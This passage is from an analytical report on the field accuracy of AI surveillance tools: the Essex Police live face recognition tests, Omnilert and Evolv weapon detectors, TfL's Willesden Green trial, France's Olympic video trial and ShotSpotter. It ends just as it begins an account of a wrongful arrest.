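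Poor probe images are the larger uncertainty. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used pictures with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and its photographers took new ones if the volunteer blinked or the picture was blurred. Even the selfies had to be in focus and show the whole face. Stills from CCTV are often much worse. The NPL acknowledges that a police force may need a different threshold for each use, but it did not test which threshold would suit CCTV.

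A test of face recognition on surveillance images would be difficult to build because few such images are available with the subjects' details attached. Governments hold millions of passport and custody photographs labelled with names, ages and places of birth, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, there is no comparable collection of surveillance images. American intelligence researchers have begun to assemble one with IJB-S, a benchmark of surveillance video. Until larger collections exist, police forces can measure error rates on surveillance images only by filming volunteers with the cameras they intend to use.

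## Field tests of live face recognition

Two research teams have had volunteers walk past street cameras to test the live face recognition software that Essex Police use, which comes from the Israeli company Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran the software on recorded video, and it recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89 per cent of the time. When University of Cambridge researchers tested it in the street in Chelmsford, at the same threshold of 55, it recognised them 50.7 per cent of the time.

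### How the two tests worked

The NPL used video from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. The same 401 volunteers whose photographs it used to test Cognitec's software mixed with the crowds. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times and had a badge scanned on every walk, so the testers knew of 3,988 occasions on which the software should have found someone. The volunteers were told to walk normally through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. The watchlist contained a custody-style photograph of each volunteer, taken the same day, and the 180,000 custody pictures from the Cognitec test.

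The NPL counted false positives by taking the volunteers' photographs off the watchlist and running the video again. At threshold 55 the software raised seven false alerts, and three people caused all of them. The false positive rate was 0.17 per cent, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. The NPL divided this rate by ten and by a hundred to estimate rates of one in 5,700 and one in 57,000 for smaller watchlists, so those estimates are just as uncertain.

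Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge tested Essex Police's live facial recognition system during police deployments. In the test, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The force's own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), dates the test to February 2025. *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* (Biometric Update) gives the recognition rate.

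| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Recorded video, London and Cardiff, summer 2022 | Live police cameras, Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Volunteers | 401 | 188 |
| Walks or observations | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| False positives | 7, with 180,000 images | 6 |

The six false positives in Chelmsford amount to one in 375 observations. If they all occurred at threshold 55 with a watchlist of about 2,000 images, the usual size in Essex, the rate was more than a hundred times the rate expected from the NPL's figures. But the Cambridge researchers also tested other thresholds, and some or all of the errors may have occurred at lower ones.

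### Why the street result was so much lower

A gap of 39 points is too large to be due to chance with this many volunteers. A slightly higher threshold would not explain it either, because raising the threshold from 55 to 63 in the NPL's test lowered the TPIR by only six points. In Chelmsford the software must have given many of the actors much lower scores, or failed to get a usable image of their faces.

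The light is one possible reason. The NPL's video came from five bright summer days, whereas the Cambridge team worked in February. Even across those summer days, the TPIR ranged from 84 to 93 per cent, partly because different volunteers attended on different days.

The NPL's watchlist photographs were also nearly ideal, because they had been taken that morning and nobody's face had aged or changed. Real watchlists include custody pictures and family photographs that may be years old. If the Cambridge watchlist contained older or poorer pictures than the NPL's, the scores would have been lower.

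The cameras and the walkers' behaviour differed too. The NPL's volunteers knew where to walk and kept their phones out of the way. According to Jennings, the Cambridge test was designed to replicate a real deployment, and the researchers also studied the effect of objects covering the face. A live system has to keep up with the crowd, whereas software running on a recording can take as long as it needs. Essex's system has a setting for how many faces it analyses in each video frame, so it might not examine every face on a busy street.

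Nobody has separated these causes. Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025) suggested that the force bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. Until someone does, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to what Essex's cameras were catching in early 2025, because it came from those cameras, while the NPL's figure better shows what the software can do with good pictures.

### Why the studies disagreed about bias

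In both studies, the software recognised Black men most often. In the Cambridge test, its recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, and the researchers reported a statistically significant difference between Black participants and other ethnic groups. In the NPL's test, the true-positive identification rate was 90.8 per cent for Black volunteers and 87.6 per cent for white volunteers, a difference the NPL reported as not statistically significant.

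The two teams may have measured nearly the same underlying difference. Suppose the scores for correct matches follow a bell curve, and Black volunteers' scores are on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white volunteers' scores. When the software recognises about half of the volunteers, many scores lie close to the threshold, and this shift produces a gap of ten percentage points. When it recognises 89 per cent, fewer scores lie near the threshold, and the gap is about five points. The NPL's gap of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so it is compatible with a true gap of five points or zero.

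The two tests may also have treated repeat walks differently. The NPL calculated a recognition rate for each volunteer and then compared the averages, so a person who walked past ten times counted once. The Cambridge actors produced about twelve observations each. If the researchers treated all 2,251 observations as independent, they would have overstated the certainty of the gap, because one person's walks tend to give similar results.

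The difference concerns wanted people, not innocent passers-by. Bland told Wilding and Booth that the Essex system was more likely to identify an offender walking past its cameras if the offender was Black, and that this needed further investigation. Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause, and report that experts think adjusting the system's settings could correct the problem.

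The Cambridge researchers suggested a lower threshold, but the NPL's results give little reason to expect that to narrow the gap, which was 3.2 points at thresholds of both 40 and 55. Lowering the threshold also revealed a difference in false positives. At 40, with 180,000 images, the software wrongly matched Black women on 10.2 per cent of their walks and white women on 0.2 per cent. The differences between groups were already statistically significant at 50.

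Essex Police state that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. At threshold 55, the NPL had little chance of finding any, because only three people had false alerts. In the Cambridge test, four of the six false positives involved Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of the observations. If the errors were independent and equally likely for everyone, four or more would involve Black people about 3 per cent of the time. The Cambridge report, as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, describes the imbalance as unlikely to be due to chance alone but "suggestive rather than conclusive". The evidence would be even weaker if one actor had caused several of the errors, as happened in the NPL's test.

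### A threshold from another company's software

Essex began regular deployments in August 2024, before either study existed. In an impact assessment published in 2025, Essex promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positives even across groups. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NPL's test of NEC's NeoFace V4, published as *Equitability study* (2023). That test could not justify a setting for Corsight's software because the two products' scales are unrelated.

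The force in fact used a setting of 55. It had tested the system on its own officers in July 2024 and recorded no false positives at 45, then chose a higher setting as a precaution. Jennings explains that there was no agreed national standard or mandatory test at the time, so each force had to get evidence from its supplier, which helps explain why Essex borrowed a figure from the NPL. The mistake would probably have done little harm, because the NPL later found that 60 on Corsight's scale was a cautious setting, with a TPIR of 86.7 per cent and less than a third as many false alerts as at 55.

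The supplier's evidence was also weak. Jennings gives results that Corsight attributed to NIST, in which the false match rate ranged from 0.0005 for white women to 0.0011 for Black women. The force's review describes the difference of 0.0006 as the lowest of any algorithm, but the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women. These rates also describe single comparisons at a very loose threshold. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a search of 2,000 independent images would produce an alert for 86 per cent of passers-by, so no force could use that setting in a street. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* adds that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited.

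### Four false alerts and a pause

Essex Police told Computer Weekly that by May 2025 it had scanned 1.7 million faces and recorded one false positive. This happened in Southend in October 2024, when officers approached the wrong person. Jennings attributes the error to a thumbnail image on the watchlist that had too few pixels. Corsight then changed the software to reject such images.

Three more false positives followed within nine days in August 2025. The first, on 18 August, came from another tiny image, of 1.9 kilobytes, which the new filter should have rejected. On 23 August a picture of reasonable quality scored 55.19, just over the threshold, and the person stopped looked much like the person wanted. On 26 August a side-on picture of a missing child matched somebody else with a score of 75.46.

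Essex Police attribute all four errors to poor-quality images. That explanation fits the two tiny pictures, but it fits the missing child's picture less well. That file was more than twice the recommended size, although it showed the child side-on, which is difficult for face recognition. A stricter threshold wouldn't have prevented that error without also excluding many correct matches. The NPL saw no false alert above 61 in its test.

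The force stopped deployments on 26 August, but its explanations differ. Jennings links the pause to the false alerts in one passage and to the Cambridge findings in another, while a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the reason was potential bias. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the data protection regulator.

During the pause, Corsight adjusted the algorithm to reduce the difference in recognition rates. The force also raised the minimum size of a face on camera from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum width of 100 pixels for faces on the watchlist. These limits should prevent some false alerts, but they may also make the software miss people who are further away, or keep wanted people off the watchlist if the police have only a small picture of them. The Cambridge and NPL tests came before these changes, so neither measured the system as it now runs.

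### No false alerts in 353,000 faces

Essex Police resumed live face recognition in April 2026. Over the next 22 deployments, the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false positives. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports these figures from a company announcement.

On the NPL's figures, 353,000 passers-by should produce about 62 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 images and six with one of 1,800. Essex Police list 16 deployments online, with watchlists of 1,872 to 2,645 images, or about 2,230 on average. At the NPL's rate, a watchlist of that average size should produce eight false alerts from the same number of passers-by, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000.

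False alerts were already much rarer than predicted before the pause. Jennings reports four in 2,586,230 faces, with an average watchlist of 2,000 images, whereas the NPL's rate predicts about 50. At the old rate of one per 650,000 faces, a run of 353,000 faces would produce no false alerts more than half the time. The clean record since April therefore does not show that the improved software reduced false alerts.

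The NPL's rate came from three people, so it could be too high by chance. But even a rate five times lower would have produced about ten false alerts before the pause, so there are probably other reasons.

The false alert rate depends partly on who walks past the camera. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, two-thirds of the watchlist pictures showed Asian or Black people, and about half of the volunteers were Asian or Black. No white volunteer had a false alert at threshold 55. At 45, which produced enough errors to compare groups, the rates were 0.12 per cent for white volunteers, 0.71 per cent for Asian volunteers and 3.52 per cent for Black volunteers. At those rates, a crowd that was 90 per cent white, 5 per cent Asian and 5 per cent Black would have had about a quarter of the test's overall rate. The make-up of the watchlist also affects the rate, but Essex Police do not normally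 collect data on it.

The systems may also count faces differently. The NPL merged repeated detections of one person on a single walk, but Essex's surprisingly high totals suggest that it may not. Before the pause, Essex averaged 34,000 faces per deployment, about as many people as the NPL estimated for a full day on Oxford Street. *Face Recognition: to Deploy or not to Deploy?* (2024) reports that police cameras in Romford, on the edge of London, detected 10,100 pedestrians in just under seven hours in February 2019. If Essex's cameras register each person several times, far fewer people could have triggered a false alert than the number of faces suggests.

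If the system counts each person three times and the make-up of the crowd cuts the false alert rate to a quarter, the eight false alerts predicted for the period since April become fewer than one. The 50 predicted before the pause become about four, which is the number Essex recorded. Both assumptions are guesses, and this match doesn't prove them right, but it shows that the NPL's rate and Essex's record can be consistent.

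The published totals are also inconsistent. Jennings gives 2.6 million faces for the 76 deployments before the pause. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) quotes a figure of 2.2 million for 2024 and 2025, a period that includes all 76. The force's web page gives "more than 108,000" for the same deployments. The page also equates a false alert risk of less than 0.2 per cent with fewer than one in 57,000, although 0.2 per cent is one in 500.

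The results also depend on how officers decide that an alert was correct. Under the force's policy (Essex Police, 2026), an alert is false if an operator rejects it on screen or an officer discovers the mistake after speaking to the person. Stopping someone gives the officer a chance to check who they are, but 30 of the 173 alerts since April did not lead to an intervention. If nobody spoke to those people, someone classified the alerts as correct by comparing two pictures by eye. One of the 16 deployments listed online is also recorded as having no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention". Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have entered a false alert in the wrong column.

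### From London's first trials to its current record

London's early results were much worse. University of Essex academics observed six Metropolitan Police trials in Soho, Romford and Stratford, and found that only eight of 42 matches (19 per cent) were correct. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the force had commissioned the review but attacked its findings. By 2024–25, more than 99 per cent of alerts were correct.

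Better software probably accounts for much of the change, but the two figures don't measure how much, because the share also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. The early figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 42 matches.

The number of arrests is an even less useful measure of accuracy. The Home Office credits live face recognition in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, according to Wilding and Booth. An arrest normally requires a correct match, but many correct matches lead to no arrest, such as when officers are only checking that someone is obeying a court order. The number of arrests therefore depends on who the police put on the watchlist as well as on the software.

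### The people the software misses

Officers often discover a false alert by stopping someone and finding out who they are. When the software misses a wanted person, nobody stops them, so there is nothing to record. Essex Police define this error in their policy, but their online deployment records have no column for it.

The published record of 173 alerts since April is not enough to work out how many wanted people the software missed. Assuming every alert was correct, it missed about 21 if it recognises 89 per cent of the wanted people who pass, or about 168 if it recognises 50.7 per cent.

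Alerts rose from 4.7 per deployment before the pause to 7.9 since April. The updated software may be catching more people, or the police may have chosen busier places or better watchlists. Alerts per face scanned have more than tripled, but part of that increase could come from the new minimum face size if the system no longer counts small faces.

Essex has checked at least once for people the live system missed. After the false alert in October 2024, staff ran the day's footage again with the threshold lowered to 40. The same five people triggered alerts, along with four others. Jennings reports that those four appeared to be on the watchlist, though the pictures were not conclusive. One of the original five was the false positive, so the live system had apparently caught four wanted people and missed four. That is close to the Cambridge result, though the numbers are tiny. The check would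 also have missed anyone who scored below 40 or whose face the software never found.

The force concluded that the software was not at fault, because the four had scored below the threshold. But a system meant to find wanted people had still missed them.

Police forces can measure misses by adding known people to the crowd. The Essex policy describes a "blue watchlist" of staff who walk past the cameras to test the system during a deployment. Even with only 20 staff each walking past once, the test would be informative, because a system with a TPIR of 89 per cent would recognise about 18 of them and one with a TPIR of 51 per cent would recognise about ten. Repeating the test in winter, in rain and on busy days would show how much the rate varies. The staff's watchlist pictures would need to be as old and as poor in quality as those of the people the police are looking for, because recent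 portraits would tend to produce a result like the NPL's.

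## Weapon, behaviour and gunshot detectors in daily use

Most public evidence about weapon detectors comes from incidents, investigations and legal disputes, because a school can't easily have people carry guns through its corridors during lessons, whereas police can test a face recognition camera by sending volunteers past it. Some operators have published alert totals for behaviour and gunshot detectors, but they define a correct alert differently.

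### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged a camera image of him as a possible gun. The company's monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand, and forwarded it to the school district within seconds, a spokesman told The Baltimore Banner.

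Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out for review at 7.04 pm. By 7.06 the district's head of school safety, its school safety manager and a Safe Schools facilitator with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

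Allen says that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a crisp packet 17 minutes after the cancellation.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later investigated why Smith, the principal, had acted on a cancelled alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Smith opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that users who zoomed in on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. Smith noticed it only after she had tried to reach safety staff and spoken to the police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds.

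The district's spokesperson first said Smith had followed protocol, then clarified three days after the incident that principals should deal directly with central security staff.

### Did the system work as intended?

Omnilert blamed the odd lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen was holding it. Its spokesman said that the picture still looked like a gun to most people, even to those who knew it wasn't one. The police had shown Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. The company declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge.

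According to the inspector general, however, the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If that explanation is right, the error resembles the raised-elbow shortcut described earlier, because the software treated the grip as a sign of a gun. This is hard to confirm from one picture. Someone would have to run the software on altered versions of it, with the item removed or the hand turned, and see when the score fell.

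In *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Tsui and Sottile quote Omnilert as saying that "the process functioned as intended". Omnilert told Fox News that the system had identified a possible threat and passed it to people for a final decision, and that the company had no further involvement once staff had marked the alert as resolved.

This describes the routing accurately, but it is a poor defence of the software's accuracy, because a program that forwarded every picture of a hand would fit the same description. The software produced a false positive, and Omnilert's reviewers, who are there to catch such errors, approved it. The district's reviewers caught it within two minutes, but the cancellation did not stop the principal, and the product is partly responsible for that. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of relying on its text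 messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

The rest of the responsibility lies with the district, which sent the alert to people who had no role in deciding on it. District officials told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but the officials could not produce attendance logs. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The report also warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

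Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner that the district had seen no false positives. He also described contacting parents when the software flagged children playing with toy weapons. He evidently doesn't count those alerts as false positives, though another district might.

Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because error rates could still differ between groups, as with face recognition. For example, the detector might work less well when a hand and the object in it had little contrast. Finding out would require comparing false alert rates for different groups of students in similar footage. Allen's grandfather,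 Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white teenagers, which no test of the software could answer.

The inspector general's report contains the closest thing to an operating record. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. The district says the software runs on more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general counted 9,500. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because an alert for a toy gun may not require the police and an alert that does bring them may still be wrong. But guns are so rare in schools that, by the base-rate calculation given earlier, only a small share of alerts should be real threats.

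On 7 November, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Officers moved students and searched the school but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* and Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Staff had attended a safety update meeting two days earlier. If the alert followed the district's normal procedure, trained reviewers had approved it, so better communication alone would not have prevented the search.

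### The gun that no camera saw

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed one student, wounded others and then shot himself. The school had Omnilert's software, which raised no alert beforehand.

In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa reports that the district said the software missed the gun because the gunman was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun wasn't visible to them. Omnilert later told WPLN News that the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that only one of those was in the cafeteria, pointed at a different part of the room. As far as the company knows, the gunman kept the weapon hidden until he reached the cafeteria.

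After the shooting, the software detected guns that police officers had drawn, including on the cafeteria camera. Omnilert takes this as proof that the software was fully functional. The detections show that it was running and could recognise an openly held gun, but not how often it would do so.

If the company's account is right, the system missed the gun because no frame the classifier examined contained it, not because the classifier failed to recognise it. The chance of detecting an armed student before an attack is roughly the product of three things: the chance that the gun is out in the open beforehand, the chance that a monitored camera then has it in view, and the chance that the software recognises it. Suppose half of attackers show the gun beforehand, a monitored camera captures it in half of those cases, and the software recognises 95 per cent of the guns captured. The school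 would get a warning in only 24 per cent of attacks. Perfect recognition would raise that to 25 per cent.

The district's spokesperson argued that the software would have worked in attacks like the one at Nashville's Covenant School in 2023, where the attacker came from outside and carried a weapon openly. That seems plausible, but it is only a prediction. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that many attackers hide their weapons until just before they use them, which leaves almost no time to respond even if detection is perfect.

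Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman wounded, is suing Omnilert. According to Security Business' *AI Gun Detection on Trial* (2026), the system's marketing said it could detect firearms "before a shot is fired" and offered "unparalleled reliability". The case also includes claims against the installer, System Integrations, which matter because Omnilert's defence is that its software was on the wrong cameras. Since the shooting, the district has put Omnilert on more cameras and added walk-through scanners from Evolv.

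### Why weapon training data is scarce

Omnilert doesn't publish its training images, but researchers who build weapon detectors describe a shortage of such images. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework*, the 2026 paper whose test results appeared earlier, trained its own weapon detector because it found no public model robust enough for surveillance.

No single public dataset had enough coverage either, so the researchers merged two. One has 8,478 pictures in five weapon categories. The other has 5,858 pictures in six categories: pistols, knives, smartphones, banknotes, wallets and cards. People hold the last four in much the same way as pistols and knives. Pictures of these four objects are the weapon-free examples mentioned earlier, and training penalised the detector whenever it reported a weapon in one of them.

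The harmless examples include only these four kinds of object, and no musical instruments, umbrellas or crisp packets. Education Week (2025) reports that Robinson, an American school district, received alerts from VOLT software for a toy gun at a basketball game, a sword from the theatre department and a rifle belonging to the colour guard, a team that performs with flags and dummy weapons. A toy gun can look exactly like a real one, so no number of training pictures would let the software reliably tell them apart on camera.

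The labels may not suit a school. The researchers put all firearms, blades and blunt objects into one category called "weapon", arguing that what matters in surveillance is whether a weapon is present. The category includes nearly 1,800 labelled baseball bats. Treating a bat as a weapon may be reasonable on a street at night, but at a school with a baseball team the detector would raise alerts at every practice, and those alerts would count as correct under its labels.

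The size of the weapon in the image is another problem. The detector shrinks each picture to 640 by 640 pixels. If a camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers ten metres of corridor at the distance where someone is standing, a 20-centimetre pistol is about 38 pixels long before shrinking and 13 after. At that size it is little more than a dark shape at the end of an arm. Pictures taken to show a weapon tend to have it large and in full view, so a detector trained on them can learn from details that a ceiling camera never records.

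Developers can make up for some of this by requiring a detection to last for several frames before it raises an alert. The same paper tested this rule on its fire and smoke detector, using 25 harmless video clips and 24 clips of fires. The rule cut the number of harmless clips that set off a false alarm from 13 to one, and the number of fires detected fell from 24 to 23. The weapon detector also uses the rule, but it may help less there, because a student can hold a crisp packet still for half a minute, while steam and clouds change shape from frame to frame.

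### Evolv's scanners and the sensitivity setting

Evolv's Express scanners screen people for weapons with low-frequency electromagnetic fields instead of camera images. As people walk between two posts, the scanner measures the size, shape and composition of what they are carrying, and software classifies it as a possible weapon or not. The scanners can detect hidden guns, but they can also flag laptops, ring binders and water bottles as weapons.

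In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving customers about Express, which was then in more than 800 schools. Evolv had advertised that the scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The complaint cites a seven-inch knife that a scanner reportedly missed in October 2022 and that a student then used in a stabbing. School officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. Evolv itself warned customers of this threshold trade-off when it introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, saying that the setting would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

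The complaint also covered Evolv's promotion of a report by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the allegation that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Buyers who relied on the report would have had no way of knowing this.

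Evolv settled by agreeing to a court order without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans misleading claims about accuracy and required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company says the regulator objected to old marketing and did not challenge the product's core efficacy. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleges that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

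Most schools nevertheless kept the scanners. Blad (2026) reports in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that five of the 65 districts with the option to cancel asked to do so. This is some evidence of customers' satisfaction but little evidence of accuracy, since a district that keeps its scanners may never learn what they missed. AI detectors have had successes too. In March 2026, Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old after one detected a loaded handgun in his backpack.

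According to figures published by Evolv, its Express scanner cleared 90.7 per cent of people during morning arrivals at Byrnes High School in South Carolina in the 2026 school year, so about one in eleven set it off. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have about 93 alerts to resolve each morning. Evolv's separate bag scanner raised an alert on 1.5 per cent of more than 336,000 bags, or about 5,000, between October 2025 and March 2026. Both figures count all alerts without separating out those that led to a weapon, so neither is an error rate, though weapons can hardly account for more than a handful.

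In a 2024 pilot of weapon scanners in New York's subway, police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. About 4 per cent of scans were false alarms, and about 9 per cent of alerts were for a knife. StateScoop reports that the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". The lower alert rate than among students doesn't show that the product had improved, because commuters carry fewer ring binders and the scanners may have been on a different setting.

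### 44,000 alerts at Willesden Green

Behaviour is harder to label than a weapon. The 2026 framework paper also describes a program trained to sort short clips into normal activity, fights and vandalism. About 4,800 links to online videos yielded only 614 usable clips of vandalism. The program classified 94 per cent of its validation clips correctly, and most of its errors came from confusing fights with normal activity. It delivers a result roughly every two seconds, so an error rate of about 5 per cent on normal clips could produce about 90 wrong classifications an hour from one camera before any filtering.

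Transport for London (TfL) ran a much broader system at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations* says the project team started with 77 possible uses and chose 11, including fare evasion, people on the track, unattended bags, and crime. The supplier, Virgin Media O2, connected the software to the station's analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old.

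The trial produced more than 44,000 alerts, and Wired said staff received 19,000 of them in real time. Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI surveillance cameras keep getting it wrong* cites Wired but states that nearly half of the alerts were "false or misdirected", and others have repeated the claim. The article mentions "19,000-plus real-time alerts requiring manual review", which is 43 per cent of the total, but that figure doesn't measure how many alerts were wrong.

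The split came from how TfL designed the system. TfL classed each type of event as either a "real-time alert", which popped up on the supervisors' screens, or "insights only", which went into the system's statistics. Someone on the track triggered a real-time alert, while all fare evasion was classed as insights only. An alert's type therefore depended on what the software was looking for, and either type could be right or wrong.

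For each alert they handled, supervisors could choose one of three labels. "Invalid" meant that the software had wrongly detected a behaviour, movement or object that TfL had defined. "Valid (Action Required)" meant a correct detection that someone had to deal with. "Valid (No Action Required)" meant a correct detection that didn't matter, such as a member of staff entering a restricted area. The share marked invalid would be the false alert rate for those alerts. Even an accurate system could still have wasted much of the supervisors' time on correct alerts that needed no action.

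TfL's definitions made that likely. The system reported anyone who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes, to try to find people at risk of harming themselves. Someone waiting that long for a friend would have set off an alert that counted as valid. To detect aggression, the software looked for raised arms, which are easier to recognise than hostility, but people also raise their arms to wave.

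The system also mistook children following their parents through the ticket gates for fare dodgers, and it had trouble telling folding bicycles from ordinary ones. The first error may be partly due to how fare dodging was defined, since TfL had asked for an alert when two people passed through a gate together. A rule exempting small children would probably have helped more than a better model.

Night-shift supervisors already knew who was in the station while it was closed, so they asked TfL to turn off every alert during those hours except the one for people on the track. This removed unwanted alerts without changing the software's accuracy.

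Some events were missed because of equipment or connection failures rather than recognition errors. A graphics processor failed, and the team realised only after a few days that events they had planned as triggers were not appearing on the dashboard. Another time, the system was offline for several days because its SIM card had used up its data allowance. A station relying on the system to spot somebody on the track would have been unprotected during these failures, and staff could not have told from the lack of alerts whether the station was safe or the system had stopped working.

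### France's Olympic trial

France tested similar software in public places around the 2024 Olympic Games, under a law that allowed it only as an experiment. The government specified eight kinds of event for the software to detect, including abandoned objects, fires, overcrowding, weapons and people in forbidden areas. The law ruled out face recognition. The users included the Paris police, the rail operator SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

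The law also required an independent evaluation, which Vie publique has published. The evaluators found that performance varied widely with the event and the place. A single accuracy figure for "behaviour detection" would have hidden these differences. The software did comparatively well at noticing people in forbidden areas, which only requires detecting a person and checking their position against a line on the image. It did badly with people who had fallen and with abandoned objects, which it has to distinguish from bins, signs and the luggage of someone standing nearby.

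An alert counted as correct if the event had occurred, even if the alert was not useful. For example, a crowd can exceed the set density for a minute and then disperse by itself.

The French Sénat concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it. It favoured a longer trial, partly because all the users had welcomed the software and the evaluators had found no harm to civil liberties in its design. Neither reason is evidence that the alerts were accurate. A report by the Assemblée nationale also supported an extension, calling the software interesting but too early to judge. The Assemblée nationale's paper on the bill for the 2030 winter Games shows that preparations for those Games have reopened the question. A longer trial will be more conclusive than the first only if its operators record the outcome of every alert and stage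 some events to count how many the software misses.

### ShotSpotter and the alerts nobody can confirm

The American company SoundThinking makes ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector. After the software classifies a sound, the company's staff listen to the recording and decide whether to alert the police. City auditors and the company have published accuracy figures for ShotSpotter that seem impossible to reconcile.

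In a 2021 report, Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent. New York City's Comptroller reported in a 2024 audit that police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent), judged 47 to be unfounded (5 per cent) and could not confirm the other 771.

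SoundThinking claims 97 per cent accuracy, based on errors that its police customers report, and a consulting firm it hired has endorsed the figure. The company argues that someone may have fired a gun even when the police find no evidence. A shooter can fire into the air, pick up the cartridge cases and leave before the police arrive.

The argument is sound, but it also weakens the 97 per cent figure. If officers find nothing, they usually can't tell whether they missed a shooter or responded to a firework, so they have no error to report. The company's method in effect counts most unconfirmed alerts as correct, while treating the auditors' 13 per cent as the accuracy counts them all as wrong. On New York's figures, the true share of correct alerts could be anywhere between 13 and 95 per cent.

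The low figure is still useful to a city deciding whether to pay for the system, because it shows how often sending officers led to evidence of a shooting, whatever made the noise. To measure the software's accuracy, a city would have to fire guns and set off fireworks in several neighbourhoods, at times and places known only to the testers, and compare the alerts with the testers' records. This test would also count the shots that the microphones missed, which do not appear in police records of alerts.

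## Wrongful arrests and why human checks missed the errors

Unlike a gunshot alert, which gives the police an address, a face search gives them a name. The school district's reviewers in Baltimore County rejected the false gun alert, but in most of the wrongful arrests below, the people assigned to check the software's result agreed with it.

### One arrest, step by step

One of the fullest public accounts is about Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. It comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit against the police, so it gives only his side.

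On 2 November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. The next day an officer played the surveillance footage on the restaurant's computer and photographed the screen with his phone. The man's face in the photos was blurred, partly in shadow and turned to one side. The lead investigator sent images to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. The investigator noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

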